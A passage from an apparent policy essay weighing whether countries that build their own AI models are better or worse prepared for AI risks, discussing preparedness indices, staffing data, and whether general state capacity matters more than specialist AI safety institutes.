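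The six builders are far ahead in the overall ranking, at 34th on average against 71st, but barely ahead on resilience. A critic of domestic models could see this as a sign that they neglect risk, but it would also be expected from the design of the index, which counts computing power and a domestic AI industry toward other pillars. Differences in wealth also make the comparison harder to interpret.

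The timing is a bigger problem, because if model-building draws people away from safety work, the effect would hardly have begun to show when the corrected index appeared in January 2026. Nigeria released its model in September 2025, and most of India's came out in 2026. Resilience also includes social and environmental policy, so a country could lose its only three frontier testers without any visible change in its score.

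Better data would follow the same countries over time, recording the number of staff and the money assigned to each of the six parts every year, starting before the model programme did. Suppose countries that build models went from ten risk specialists each to 14, while similar countries that don't went from six to 12. A ranking would still put the builders ahead because they have more specialists. But they added four while the others added six, which suggests that each builder would have added about two more if it had not built models. Twenty or thirty countries might be enough to detect a large effect, if governments were willing to publish the figures.

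Staff records from even one country would help show how building models affects preparedness. If India's model-builders recruited from its cyber agency, that would be direct evidence that the two compete for the same people. Model-building would be helping preparedness if engineers moved from Sarvam to the safety institute.

### The case for strong states over AI institutes

Some people would say that counting AI institutes is the wrong way to measure preparedness. They would argue that a country survives an AI disaster for the same reasons it survives a flood or a bank run: the electricity company has spare parts, the central bank can give orders, and people believe what the health ministry tells them. A poor country with few skilled people might do better to have them repair the electricity grid than work at an AI institute.

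There is good reason to be cautious about specialised rankings. Ghana is 78th in the Oxford ranking and has no well-known safety institute, but its central bank still acted on the November attacks. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so existing regulators already do most of the preparedness work. In health, the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, but both then had high Covid-19 death rates for rich countries.

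The World Bank has tried to separate general capacity from deliberate AI policy. Its researchers predicted each country's IMF score from its research and the sophistication of what it produces and exports, then looked for countries that scored higher than predicted. They treat the difference as a sign of policy choices. It may partly reflect those choices, but it also includes measurement error and the effects of anything the prediction leaves out, such as honest courts or good telephone service. The IMF score is about adopting AI, so a country that beats the prediction may be no better at surviving an attack.

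General capacity and specialist knowledge multiply each other. For a warning to protect anyone, somebody has to recognise the danger and somebody has to act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country relying on foreign warnings learns of 40% of dangers in time, and that an institute of its own would raise this to 80%. A state that acts on 60% of warnings would go from handling 24% of dangers to 48%. One that acts on only 10% would go from 4% to 8%, and could do better by learning to act on half the warnings it already gets:

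$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$$

The argument is strongest for the weakest states, where basic competence should usually come first. It is much less convincing for India or Brazil, which can run elections for hundreds of millions of people and could run a laboratory with 30 staff. General competence also doesn't enable a government to judge whether a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Germany, which is sixth in the Oxford ranking and has one of the world's more capable civil services, still concluded this summer that it needed specialists.
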